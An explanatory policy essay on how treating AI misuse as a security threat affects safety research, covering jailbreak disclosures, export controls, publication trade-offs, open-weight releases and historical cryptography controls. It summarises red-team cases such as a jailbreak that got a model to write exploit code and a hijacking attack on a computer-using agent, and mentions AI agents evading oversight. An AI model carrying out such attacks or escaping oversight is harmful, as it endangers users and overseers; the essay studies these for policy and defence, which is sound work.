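# When treating AI misuse as a security threat helps or hurts safety research

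## What does it mean to treat AI misuse as a security threat?

AI misuse means using an AI system to do deliberate harm, such as breaking into computers or making weapons. Since early 2025, the British and American governments have increasingly treated it as a matter of national security and have turned to classified tests, export controls, vetted access and government review before release. These measures also affect AI safety researchers, because they often need the same knowledge and models that governments want to keep away from attackers.

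One flaw in an AI model received both kinds of handling. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, in Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic had released on June 9. The jailbreak got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, to write code demonstrating an attack. Part of the response was ordinary repair work. Anthropic went through the findings with Amazon and trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) publicly describes the flaw and the repair.

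The national-security side of government handled the rest. Amazon's chief executive personally called the Treasury Secretary, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). On June 12, the government used an export-control order to bar all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials gave no specifics about their concern in the letter. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

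Government involvement alone does not explain the difference. In July 2025, government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. They found two vulnerabilities and combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control the computer systems the agent could reach. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company fixed the problem within one business day, and OpenAI made the episode public in September. Anthropic responded similarly when government testers found a jailbreak in its classifiers. It rebuilt the safeguards to address the weakness and then disclosed it in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

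The ordinary commercial route is not reliably open either. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain that most developers offer outsiders no proper way to report a jailbreak, and that OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for weapons-related findings require participants to stay silent even after a fix. Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks is much less restrictive, which they attribute to pressure on the company after the June order. If they are right, the order was a heavy-handed security measure that indirectly led to some openness.

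### Misuse, misalignment and what research needs

Misalignment is a different problem from misuse. It occurs when an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend, and it does not require an attacker. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes safety from security in the usual way, by intent, treating unintended failures as safety problems and deliberate attacks as security problems. Misuse does not fit neatly into this division. It is deliberate, but the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counts malicious use as a safety problem. The distinction is also partly an accident of English. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, notes that Chinese has a single word, *ānquán*, for both ideas.

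Safety research here means work that finds, measures or reduces dangerous behaviour in AI systems, whether the danger comes from misuse or misalignment. Its branches need different kinds of information and access. Someone who tests whether a model would help a bioweapon maker needs dangerous information, because nobody can grade an answer about a pathogen without knowing what a correct one looks like. The tester also benefits from access that customers and real attackers don't have. When Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, the company supplied unreleased prototypes and model variants with certain guardrails removed. It also let the testers read the reasoning of its monitoring models and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. This access let the institute find weaknesses faster, and OpenAI said it received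 more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

Research on misalignment mostly requires access to a model rather than dangerous knowledge. A researcher studying whether a system deceives its overseers needs a capable model, and often access to its internal workings, but seldom needs to know about pathogens or explosives. Loss of control is an exception. Whether an AI agent could break out of the computer that confines it depends largely on its hacking skill, so a test for this looks a lot like a test for cyber misuse. Some research, such as studying how small, freely downloadable models compute, requires neither sensitive information nor the latest system.

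Restricting access to a model affects nearly everyone, unlike restricting dangerous information, which mainly affects people who study misuse. For example, an order meant to keep foreign hackers from using a model also shuts out a foreign scientist who wants to test it for deception.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

International relations scholars use the term "securitization" for the process by which governments come to treat a problem as a security threat. Ole Wæver coined the term in the 1990s, and he, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde set out the standard version of the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, a securitizing actor, typically someone with authority such as a minister, declares that something threatens the survival of a "referent object", the thing that deserves protection, most often the state. The problem becomes a security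 issue if an audience accepts this claim, so measuring the harm it does can't show whether it is one. Acceptance also allows the actor to take measures that ordinary politics would resist, such as secrecy.

Road deaths are often compared with deaths from terrorism. De Wilde and Andrej Zwitter cite about 150,000 traffic deaths a year across 56 countries and a worldwide average of 5,312 deaths a year from terrorism between 1994 and 2004. Governments address road deaths through licensing and speed limits, but they use emergency powers against terrorism.

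A meeting in Washington on April 7, 2026 fits most of the scheme. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of large banks to warn them about Claude Mythos Preview, a newly announced Anthropic model that could find and exploit critical software flaws. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) describes the meeting as urgent and closed-door. The meeting had authoritative speakers, a threat, a financial system to protect and an audience, but no exceptional measure. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), the officials wanted to make sure that banks knew of the risk and were taking precautions, which is ordinary financial supervision. The exceptional measure came two months later with the export order.

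A successful claim that something is a security threat can also be true, and Anthropic itself rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Scholars in this tradition still tend to distrust securitization because it removes a subject from normal scrutiny. Some disagree, including Anatol Lieven, who has argued that climate change needs more of it because a security framing would bring in military officers, whom conservatives tend to respect. He accepts that such framing can also lead governments to overreact, as in the "war" on drugs.

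Later scholars, often grouped as the Paris School, noticed that much securitization happens through bureaucratic routine rather than dramatic speech. For example, an official adds a nationality question to an access form, or an agency makes clearance a condition of a job. These routines may matter more for research because they last longer than emergency measures. The June export order lasted eighteen days, but on the day it ended Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models, advance sight of its threat reports and dedicated staff for joint work, all with no end date.

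In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) looked for threat-based and risk-based language in twenty-five American texts from government, technical organisations and the press. Threat-based language names an adversary and calls for urgent and exceptional action, while risk-based language treats harm as something to manage over the long run with precautions and regulation. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the President and Congress, mentions China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 10.67% of the report's marked passages as "militarization" and 3.34% as "regulation". For President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. Unsurprisingly, an agency's mandate seems to shape the language it uses. The sample is small, and counts of vocabulary cannot show what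 any agency went on to do. Their more useful argument is that the effect of securitization depends less on whom a government claims to protect than on how it frames the threat and which measures it adopts.

### The label and the instruments

A government can quickly label a problem a security threat, but researchers are affected by the policy instruments it uses, and it can easily change either without the other. Biden's executive order required developers of models above a certain size to report on training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells observe that drug and aircraft makers have similar duties, and that nobody has to declare an exceptional threat before imposing them.

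Classification restricts government information by law to people who hold a security clearance and need to know it. A university's own discovery is not government information, so it does not become classified just because it is alarming. But a government can classify the tests it runs and the scores it considers worrying. For example, the American executive order of June 2, 2026 applies to models based on a classified threshold of cyber capability.

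An export control requires a government licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners. The main American statute for dual-use technology, which has both beneficial and harmful uses, is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Act lets the Commerce Department privately notify a single company that it now needs a licence. The department has sent these "is informed" letters fairly regularly about chips bound for China, and it does not publish them. The article considers the Act the most likely basis for the June order, but calls the order's breadth unprecedented.

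The law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, called a deemed export. An engineer in Boston who shows controlled source code to a French colleague there may need the same licence as for sending it to France. The June order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees through this rule.

Vetting determines which people can be trusted with classified information or other restricted resources. A government may investigate someone before granting a clearance. Companies also vet users. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

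Government testing before release lets officials examine a model, and often its safeguards, while the developer can still change them. CAISI does this through voluntary agreements with companies. A government elsewhere could require models to pass the same test before release, which would make the result far more consequential.

Criminal enforcement punishes people for what they do with a system, or for possessing it. In February 2025 the British government announced plans to outlaw the possession of AI tools optimised to make child sexual abuse images. A ban on possession also applies to researchers who want to study such a tool, unless legislators add an exception.

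These instruments affect safety research through four channels. Information sharing is the flow of findings among developers, testers and agencies. Security institutions can contribute to it as well as restrict it. Anthropic, for example, says its government testers brought valuable expertise in intelligence analysis and threat modelling to their work on its safeguards. Access determines who can work on a capable model, and how deeply. Openness is the scientific practice of publishing methods and results so that outsiders can check them. International cooperation includes joint tests, shared standards and research teams with members of many nationalities. One instrument can help one channel and hurt another. For example, officials may learn more about a model from testing before release while the public learns nothing new.

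### From "safety" to "security"

Britain was the first to change the label, when Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. Under the government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would run a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and partner with the defence ministry's science laboratory. It would work on weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, but not on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

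That is hard to reconcile with the record on bias. When Rishi Sunak's government set up the institute in 2023, he described a remit running from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* (2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on technology and society, objected that the government had cut bias out and left it unclear who would take it on. Ten days after the renaming, Kyle answered that other parts of his department handled such questions.

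Among other critics, the Center for AI Policy took no position on the merits of bias work but feared that a focus on harms with a clear perpetrator would neglect faults in the systems themselves. It compared this to checking an aeroplane's pilot but not the aeroplane. Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, warned of superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" as armed forces took up AI, and wanted evaluators to stay out of industry partnerships. The government had announced such a partnership, with Anthropic, in the same press release. Bhatti, by contrast, in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, thought the institute already focused too much on risk and should promote the use of AI.

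The aeroplane objection matters most for misalignment research, and Kyle partly answered it. In a written statement to Parliament on February 24, Kyle (2025) cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users, and gave the institute a role in dealing with those risks.

The American change followed on June 3, 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" without adding "security". He also complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Yet almost all the tasks listed in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) are security tasks. CAISI would lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological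 and chemical weapons, and would look for backdoors and covert malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems. The statement includes no comparable task for American models that misbehave on their own.

MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the American change as the old mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, was more pessimistic than either before the change, telling Axios in *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* that efforts up to then had been "largely ineffective anyway".

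The Mythos models shifted the dispute from names to government powers. Nine days after the bankers' meeting of April 2026, Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) described dread among policymakers at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The executive order and the export controls followed in June. That same month, the House Science Committee (2026) had a draft bill for a "Center for AI Security and Innovation", which would add "security", the word Lutnick had left out, to the American body's name.

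In Britain the meaning of "security" has widened to cover some failures of AI systems themselves, as well as their misuse. The AI Security Institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. In October 2026 ministers said they would explore stronger legal protection for hospitals and utilities against AI-related risks, including loss of control, where autonomous systems evade human oversight. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) also describes work on how to report near misses and how to respond when AI agents cause an incident. Most of this is still being explored, and ministers have yet to settle the details with Parliament, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out.

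## When does publishing a dangerous finding help defenders more than attackers?

Publishing a flaw informs both people who can fix it and people who want to exploit it. Officials who treat misuse as a security threat tend to worry about the exploiters, while academics tend to trust that someone will fix the flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out what determines whether publication raises or lowers the harm from deliberate misuse. They leave aside the ordinary benefits of open science, so publishing a finding can increase that harm and still be worthwhile.

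### What each side gains

Publishing a finding helps only the attackers who can use it and would not have discovered it themselves or heard it from other attackers. Those who gain most are in the middle, able to apply a finding but not to make it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone", and who falls in it depends on what the researcher releases. Ready-made code helps less skilled attackers, and a trained model helps those who could never have paid to train one. An insight released without code or a model mostly helps capable groups that were already close to finding it.

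Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what decision about publishing they want the whole field to make. They don't count the common argument among researchers that publishing can't do much harm because another team will soon publish the same result.

Like attackers, defenders may already know about a finding or be unable to use it. How much publication helps them also depends on whether a fix exists and will reach everyone who needs it. A centrifuge design, for example, helps a country build a nuclear bomb but doesn't help anyone build better shelters. In 2003 the security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete fix was for each building to stop using master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Biologists later had a similar dispute over the H5N1 bird-flu papers.

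### Why software norms fit AI badly

Blaze had applied the habits of computer security to locks. Researchers in that field usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. This suits software because the maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the same flaw, so keeping it secret gives little protection.

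OpenAI applied this idea from computer security to GPT-2, a text generator, in February 2019. It held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news, and it described the staged release as "an experiment in responsible disclosure", an older name for the same practice. Its critics also drew on computer security. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published it to show that any attacker could do the same. One of them objected that OpenAI's delay was several months, while software researchers often wait only about a month.

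Shevlane and Dafoe thought the comparison with software vulnerabilities was misleading. AI often imitates people, so the weakness it exploits may be a social habit rather than a flaw in code. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit that a software patch can't fix. Warning the public about fakes may also make people distrust true information.

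Detection software only partly protects against misuse of a published model. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, so that others could learn to detect such articles. The team found that if an attacker first filtered Grover's articles through its own detector, the remaining articles were harder to catch. The likely defenders were also large companies such as Facebook, which already had many AI researchers, so they learned less from the publication than a poorly funded attacker would. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing does net security harm in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

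The 2020 argument seems weaker in some areas now. Much of the alarm in 2026 has been about hacking, where the target is software that defenders can patch. The leading AI models have also become easier to repair, because most people use them through the developer's own servers. OpenAI, for example, repaired ChatGPT Agent quickly. The argument still largely holds for cloned voices and fake articles.

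AI has weakened the case for disclosure in software itself. Firefox's security fixes become public before the updated browser reaches users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, could work backwards from the fixes to the flaws. The model built working attacks on six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each. Firefox has over 200 million users, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Publishing a fix therefore also reveals the flaw, and attackers can now cheaply build an attack from it before most users have installed the update.

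### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose a flaw does one unit of harm a month from the moment attackers know about it until someone fixes it. The finder says nothing, and nobody fixes the flaw for T = 24 months. Attackers find it on their own at a rate of λ = 0.05 a month, which means an average wait of 20 months and a 70% chance that they find it within the two years. The probability that they know by month t is 1 − e^(−λt). Adding this up over the whole period gives the expected harm:

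T − (1 − e^(−λT))/λ = 24 − (1 − 0.301)/0.05 ≈ 10 units

Immediate publication means attackers don't have to find the flaw themselves, so harm starts at once and lasts until the fix. A private warning followed by a fix in two months gives attackers only those two months to find the flaw on their own, and the same formula with T = 2 gives about 0.1 units of harm.

| What the finder does | Expected harm if λ = 0.05 | Expected harm if λ = 0.01 |
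|---|---|---|
| Says nothing, no fix for 24 months | 10.0 | 2.7 |
| Publishes at once, fix in 2 months | 2 | 2 |
| Publishes at once, no fix for 24 months | 24 | 24 |
| Warns privately, fix in 2 months | 0.1 | 0.02 |

When someone can fix the flaw, warning them privately is clearly the best option. The choice is harder when the developer has no reporting channel or ignores the warning, because the finder must then either publish or keep quiet. In that case, publishing reduces harm only if it leads to a fix soon enough. With λ = 0.05, the break-even time is 10 months, which equals the expected harm from secrecy. If the flaw is obscure and λ is 0.01, it falls to under three months.

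AI probably raises λ for software flaws, since a model that finds bugs for defenders can also find them for attackers. At λ = 0.2, secrecy leads to about 19 of the possible 24 units of harm, and publication is better even if the fix takes a year and a half. The Firefox result means that coordinated disclosure is also less safe. If attackers can read a fix half a month before users receive it, the harm from coordinated disclosure rises from 0.1 units to about 0.6.

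The model's most important omission is the value of a finding to other researchers. If publication is worth three units to people working on related problems, the break-even time at λ = 0.01 rises from under three months to nearly six. The model also treats attackers as one group and every fix as complete. It leaves out the chance that publication itself speeds up the repair, by bringing in more people or embarrassing the company. It doesn't cover misalignment either. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their framework could extend to accidents, with careless users in place of attackers, but the main remedy for accidents is to repair the technology itself.

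### Four kinds of AI finding

A jailbreak of a model that runs on its developer's servers is the closest thing in AI to a software flaw. The developer can retrain a classifier and protect every user at once, as Anthropic did after Amazon's discovery, so warning the developer privately before publishing works well. It works less well if the same jailbreak succeeds against several companies' models, because the finder has to warn all of them and wait for the slowest. Some governments also require companies to report flaws to them, so more people know about a flaw before it is fixed. For an open-weight model, nobody can repair the copies already downloaded. Publishing a jailbreak for such a model is like publishing a software flaw that has no fix, although it adds little for skilled attackers, who can retrain the model to drop its safeguards anyway.

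A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Attackers learn little from the score alone except that the model is worth trying, while defenders get time to prepare. Epoch's Firefox result, for example, gives browser makers a reason to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it. The prompts and tools behind such a result are more dangerous, because a less skilled attacker could reuse them. An evaluator can therefore publish the score early and withhold the prompts and tools. This is harder in biology, where the test answers may themselves be dangerous and there may be no vaccine.

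Research on safeguards can also help attackers, who can train against a published detector, as the Grover team found. It makes sense to publish how a safeguard works and how often it fails, but to keep the trained classifier private. Outside scrutiny is especially valuable for safeguards because they often turn out weaker than they looked. For example, "unlearning" is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite research that broke leading unlearning methods by retraining models on as few as ten unrelated examples. If the methods had stayed secret, developers might still be relying on them.

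Publishing a model's weights (its trained parameters) helps attackers more than publishing anything else. Attackers avoid the cost of training a model, and no later fix reaches every copy. Published weights also help safety researchers more than any paper could.

### What safety researchers do with open weights

The framework by Tse and colleagues, produced jointly by Z.AI and Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, lists several uses of open weights in research. Some alignment research and some work on interpretability, the study of how a model computes its answers, require direct access to the model's parameters, which a developer's ordinary online service does not give. Other scientists can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model and check the developer's claims about it. Red teams can attack it with the tools real adversaries would use. However, open weights alone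 do not let anyone reproduce the training, because developers usually keep the data and code private.

This matters most for misalignment research, which depends mainly on access to models. An order like the one in June can cut researchers off from a company's servers, but not from an open-weight model on their own computers. Security officials worry that open weights can't be recalled once released, but this is also why researchers can depend on them.

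Open models are also close enough to the frontier for the results to be relevant. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the leading closed models on December 3, 2026. Researchers who want to understand a particular closed model still have to hope that an open one behaves similarly. To get around this, *Position* (2025) proposes requiring any company that releases a frontier model to also release a small "analog", distilled from the large model and trained with the same data and objectives. Outsiders would study the analog, and the company would use what they learned to make the large model safer. The analog would expose much less hacking ability, but it may not show the behaviour that makes a large model worrying.

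Political support for open weights is based largely on other reasons. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August cites competition, wider economic access and American leadership as reasons to support them.

### Why nobody can take a release back

A developer can shut down an online service, but once other people have copies of a model, it cannot delete those copies, see how they are used, or make people install an improved version. Licences are a weak substitute for that control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

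Safeguards inside the weights do not last well either. According to Tse and colleagues, a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training, and an attacker can get the model to write those examples. Users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident when they retrain a model for a harmless purpose. The largest models need expensive hardware and expertise, so for now the risk comes mainly from well-funded groups, but one such group can publish a version without the safeguards for everyone else.

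Developers often defend releasing a model by saying that similar models are already available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested what someone could get them to do by tampering with them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Other companies' open models did about as well, so by this measure the release added little risk.

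Marginal risk is a fair way to judge one company's decision, but a poor basis for a rule for all companies. Each release can add only a little risk beyond the last, and Tse and colleagues warn that these increases add up. Shevlane and Dafoe gave a similar reason for ignoring what other teams are about to publish.

Few developers do the testing that either approach requires. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation practices the paper proposed, and most met none.

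### Releasing models in tiers

Several proposals would replace the choice between open and closed release with a series of steps. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. A model is green if even a maliciously retrained version would pose acceptable risk, and its developer can publish the weights. For a yellow model, the developer would release in stages or limit access to vetted researchers and auditors. A red model has crossed a line such as giving serious help with biological weapons, and the developer would suspend release. The developer has to judge the model by the most a capable attacker could get out of it, so an open model reaches each threshold sooner than a closed one.

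Özcan and colleagues had already suggested how restricted access might work. Credentialed researchers could download the weights under rules like those of UK Biobank, which holds medical data. Others could experiment in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can't obtain the weights. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines, combines staged release with support for defenders and research on whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence.

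Vetted downloads would preserve most of the research value for people who qualify, but a student at an unknown university might not. A sandbox is of limited use for interpretability unless researchers can see and change the model's internals. Özcan and colleagues admit that some future models may be too dangerous for any tier, which would leave most of the world without access.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people got access through Z.AI's servers, and Z.AI published the weights last. This resembles coordinated disclosure, except that the delay gives defenders time to repair other software rather than the model itself. Tse and colleagues present the release as a good example, but Z.AI co-wrote their framework, and Epoch used GLM-5.3 to break into Firefox. The staged release may have given defenders useful time, but it did not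 make the published weights harmless.

How much harm followed is in dispute. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in the autumn that little had visibly changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. He thought that even a leak of Claude Mythos in April would have sped up existing risks rather than created a disaster. After a wave of critical software vulnerabilities that some people called "Black October", Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He pointed out that an attack needs several things to go right. For example, Epoch's Firefox attack could steal a visitor's files, but only if the attacker got people to visit a malicious website. That is a good reason to doubt the most dramatic predictions, though a month or two without a catastrophe is weak evidence about the long-term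 effects of a permanent release.

### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights themselves less dangerous. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company introduced the model in October 2026 as a further-trained version of Kimi K3 and promised to release the weights by November 4. In July, CAISI had already found K3 better at writing exploits than GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

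Moonshot's new model kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as it was trained. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced this improvement to security-related content in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

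Moonshot then compared the released model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved 33.3% on the same test, and that V4.1-Flash, an open model from Moonshot's rival DeepSeek, solved 85.7%. The cuts doubled the failure rate but removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

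The modest effect is not very surprising, since writing an exploit takes many of the same skills as ordinary programming. Moonshot also started from K3, so the cuts probably did not remove what K3 had already learned. Tse and colleagues consider data filtering one of the most durable defences for open-weight models, because a user cannot reactivate an ability the model never acquired, but the studies they cite filtered the data before the model's first training. Filtering may also work better for biology, where a developer can leave out dangerous material with less damage to the model's other skills.

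Publishing the comparison was sensible because it showed other developers how little this kind of filtering achieves and revealed hardly anything that attackers couldn't have found by trying the model.

Moonshot defended the release on the principle that open weights should not extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability. It said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open access helps defenders check old code that rarely gets a security review. If every developer followed this principle, defenders would always have some months with a stronger closed model before attackers could download an equivalent. Whether that is enough time depends on how quickly defenders can patch. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models trailed closed ones in hacking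 ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch in October, found a similar gap.

UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) followed in December. The institute tested both models on new cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack. The models performed about equally well on three, and neither completed the hardest one. So by November, less than five months after the export order on Mythos 5, anyone with enough hardware could download a model with comparable hacking ability.

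## What did controls on cryptography do to research?

The United States had a similar dispute over encryption, the scrambling of information so that only someone with the right key can read it. The government regulated encryption exports like weapons exports until the end of 1996, and did not substantially relax its controls until 2000. The controls seem to have slowed academic research only a little, mainly because officials failed to get the harshest ones adopted. The controls did more lasting damage to the software that ordinary people used.

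### A warning letter

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign governments' codes and protects American ones. It had few rivals in the United States until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people who have never met to agree on a secret key while others listen in. A year later, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA, a related system based on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. They offered their report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and received 7,000 requests.

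Arms-export rules required a licence to send cryptographic devices abroad. The rules exempted published information, but it was unclear whether presenting a new result at a conference counted as an export. In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a symposium at Cornell, and warned that speakers on cryptography might face prosecution. He gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that a Senate committee found he had acted on his own initiative. The NSA's declassified history adds that he had already been promoting the idea inside the agency.

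Hellman had tried to avoid this kind of trouble by asking NSA staff which areas of research to stay away from, but they would not tell him. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), after the letter Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but could not rule out a prosecution. He told Hellman that the university would defend him, but that if he lost, "we can't pay your fine and we can't go to jail for you". He also advised against letting two graduate students present their own papers, since a long court case would be harder on them than on a tenured professor. Hellman gave the talks while the students stood beside him on stage, and the government took no action. The legal question stayed open, and *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) was still calling for legislation seven years later.

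The Patent Office went further than Meyer. George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device and received an order to keep it secret or risk a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office didn't explain the order, say how long it would last or tell him how to appeal. The order ended in June 1978, about two months later, after public protests.

### Voluntary review

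Admiral Bobby Inman, who became director of the NSA the same month as Meyer's letter, first sought legislation. His staff drafted a bill to create a board that could hold back sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years, with prison terms for violators. Congress and the Carter administration wanted looser controls, and the bill failed.

Inman then tried persuasion. He visited Berkeley, where he and a hostile faculty talked past each other for an hour. A vice chancellor then asked his colleagues what they would do if Inman was telling the truth about the danger. The discussion turned to possible compromises, and in 1980 the American Council on Education set up a nine-member study group of academics, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel.

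The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members, who had neither sought nor received security clearances, could not assess the need for secrecy. It recommended a voluntary trial instead, in which the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would promptly return each manuscript with any request for changes, deletions or delay, and explain the request as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser, but authors and publishers could ignore the result.

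By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through this process. The NSA thought two of them affected national security, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how it resolved those cases. That low number leaves out people who kept their papers to themselves or chose another subject, so it doesn't prove the controls were harmless.

Researchers had several reasons to cooperate. The review added little delay because it ran alongside the journal's own. MIT already sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. Hellman voted for the scheme because he had come to think the agency had a legitimate interest. The NSA also helped lift a secrecy order on a patent application by Shamir, who thanked it.

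Davida, the only member of the group to vote against the scheme, argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge about real systems, and that voluntary review might be a first step towards compulsory review. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through while the agency and the journal were still reading it. Neither fear seems to have come true as expected. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the scheme lasted for about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

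The National Security Agency's (NSA) influence over research money is harder to assess. From 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF) sent the NSA cryptography proposals for comment, but would not accept objections without reasons. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals from Adleman and Rivest and offered to discuss funding them itself. Adleman feared that his work would be classified. The NSF eventually funded both men, though Rivest's grant took until September 1981 because MIT objected to a new clause requiring researchers to hold back potentially classifiable results for up to sixty days while the government reviewed them.

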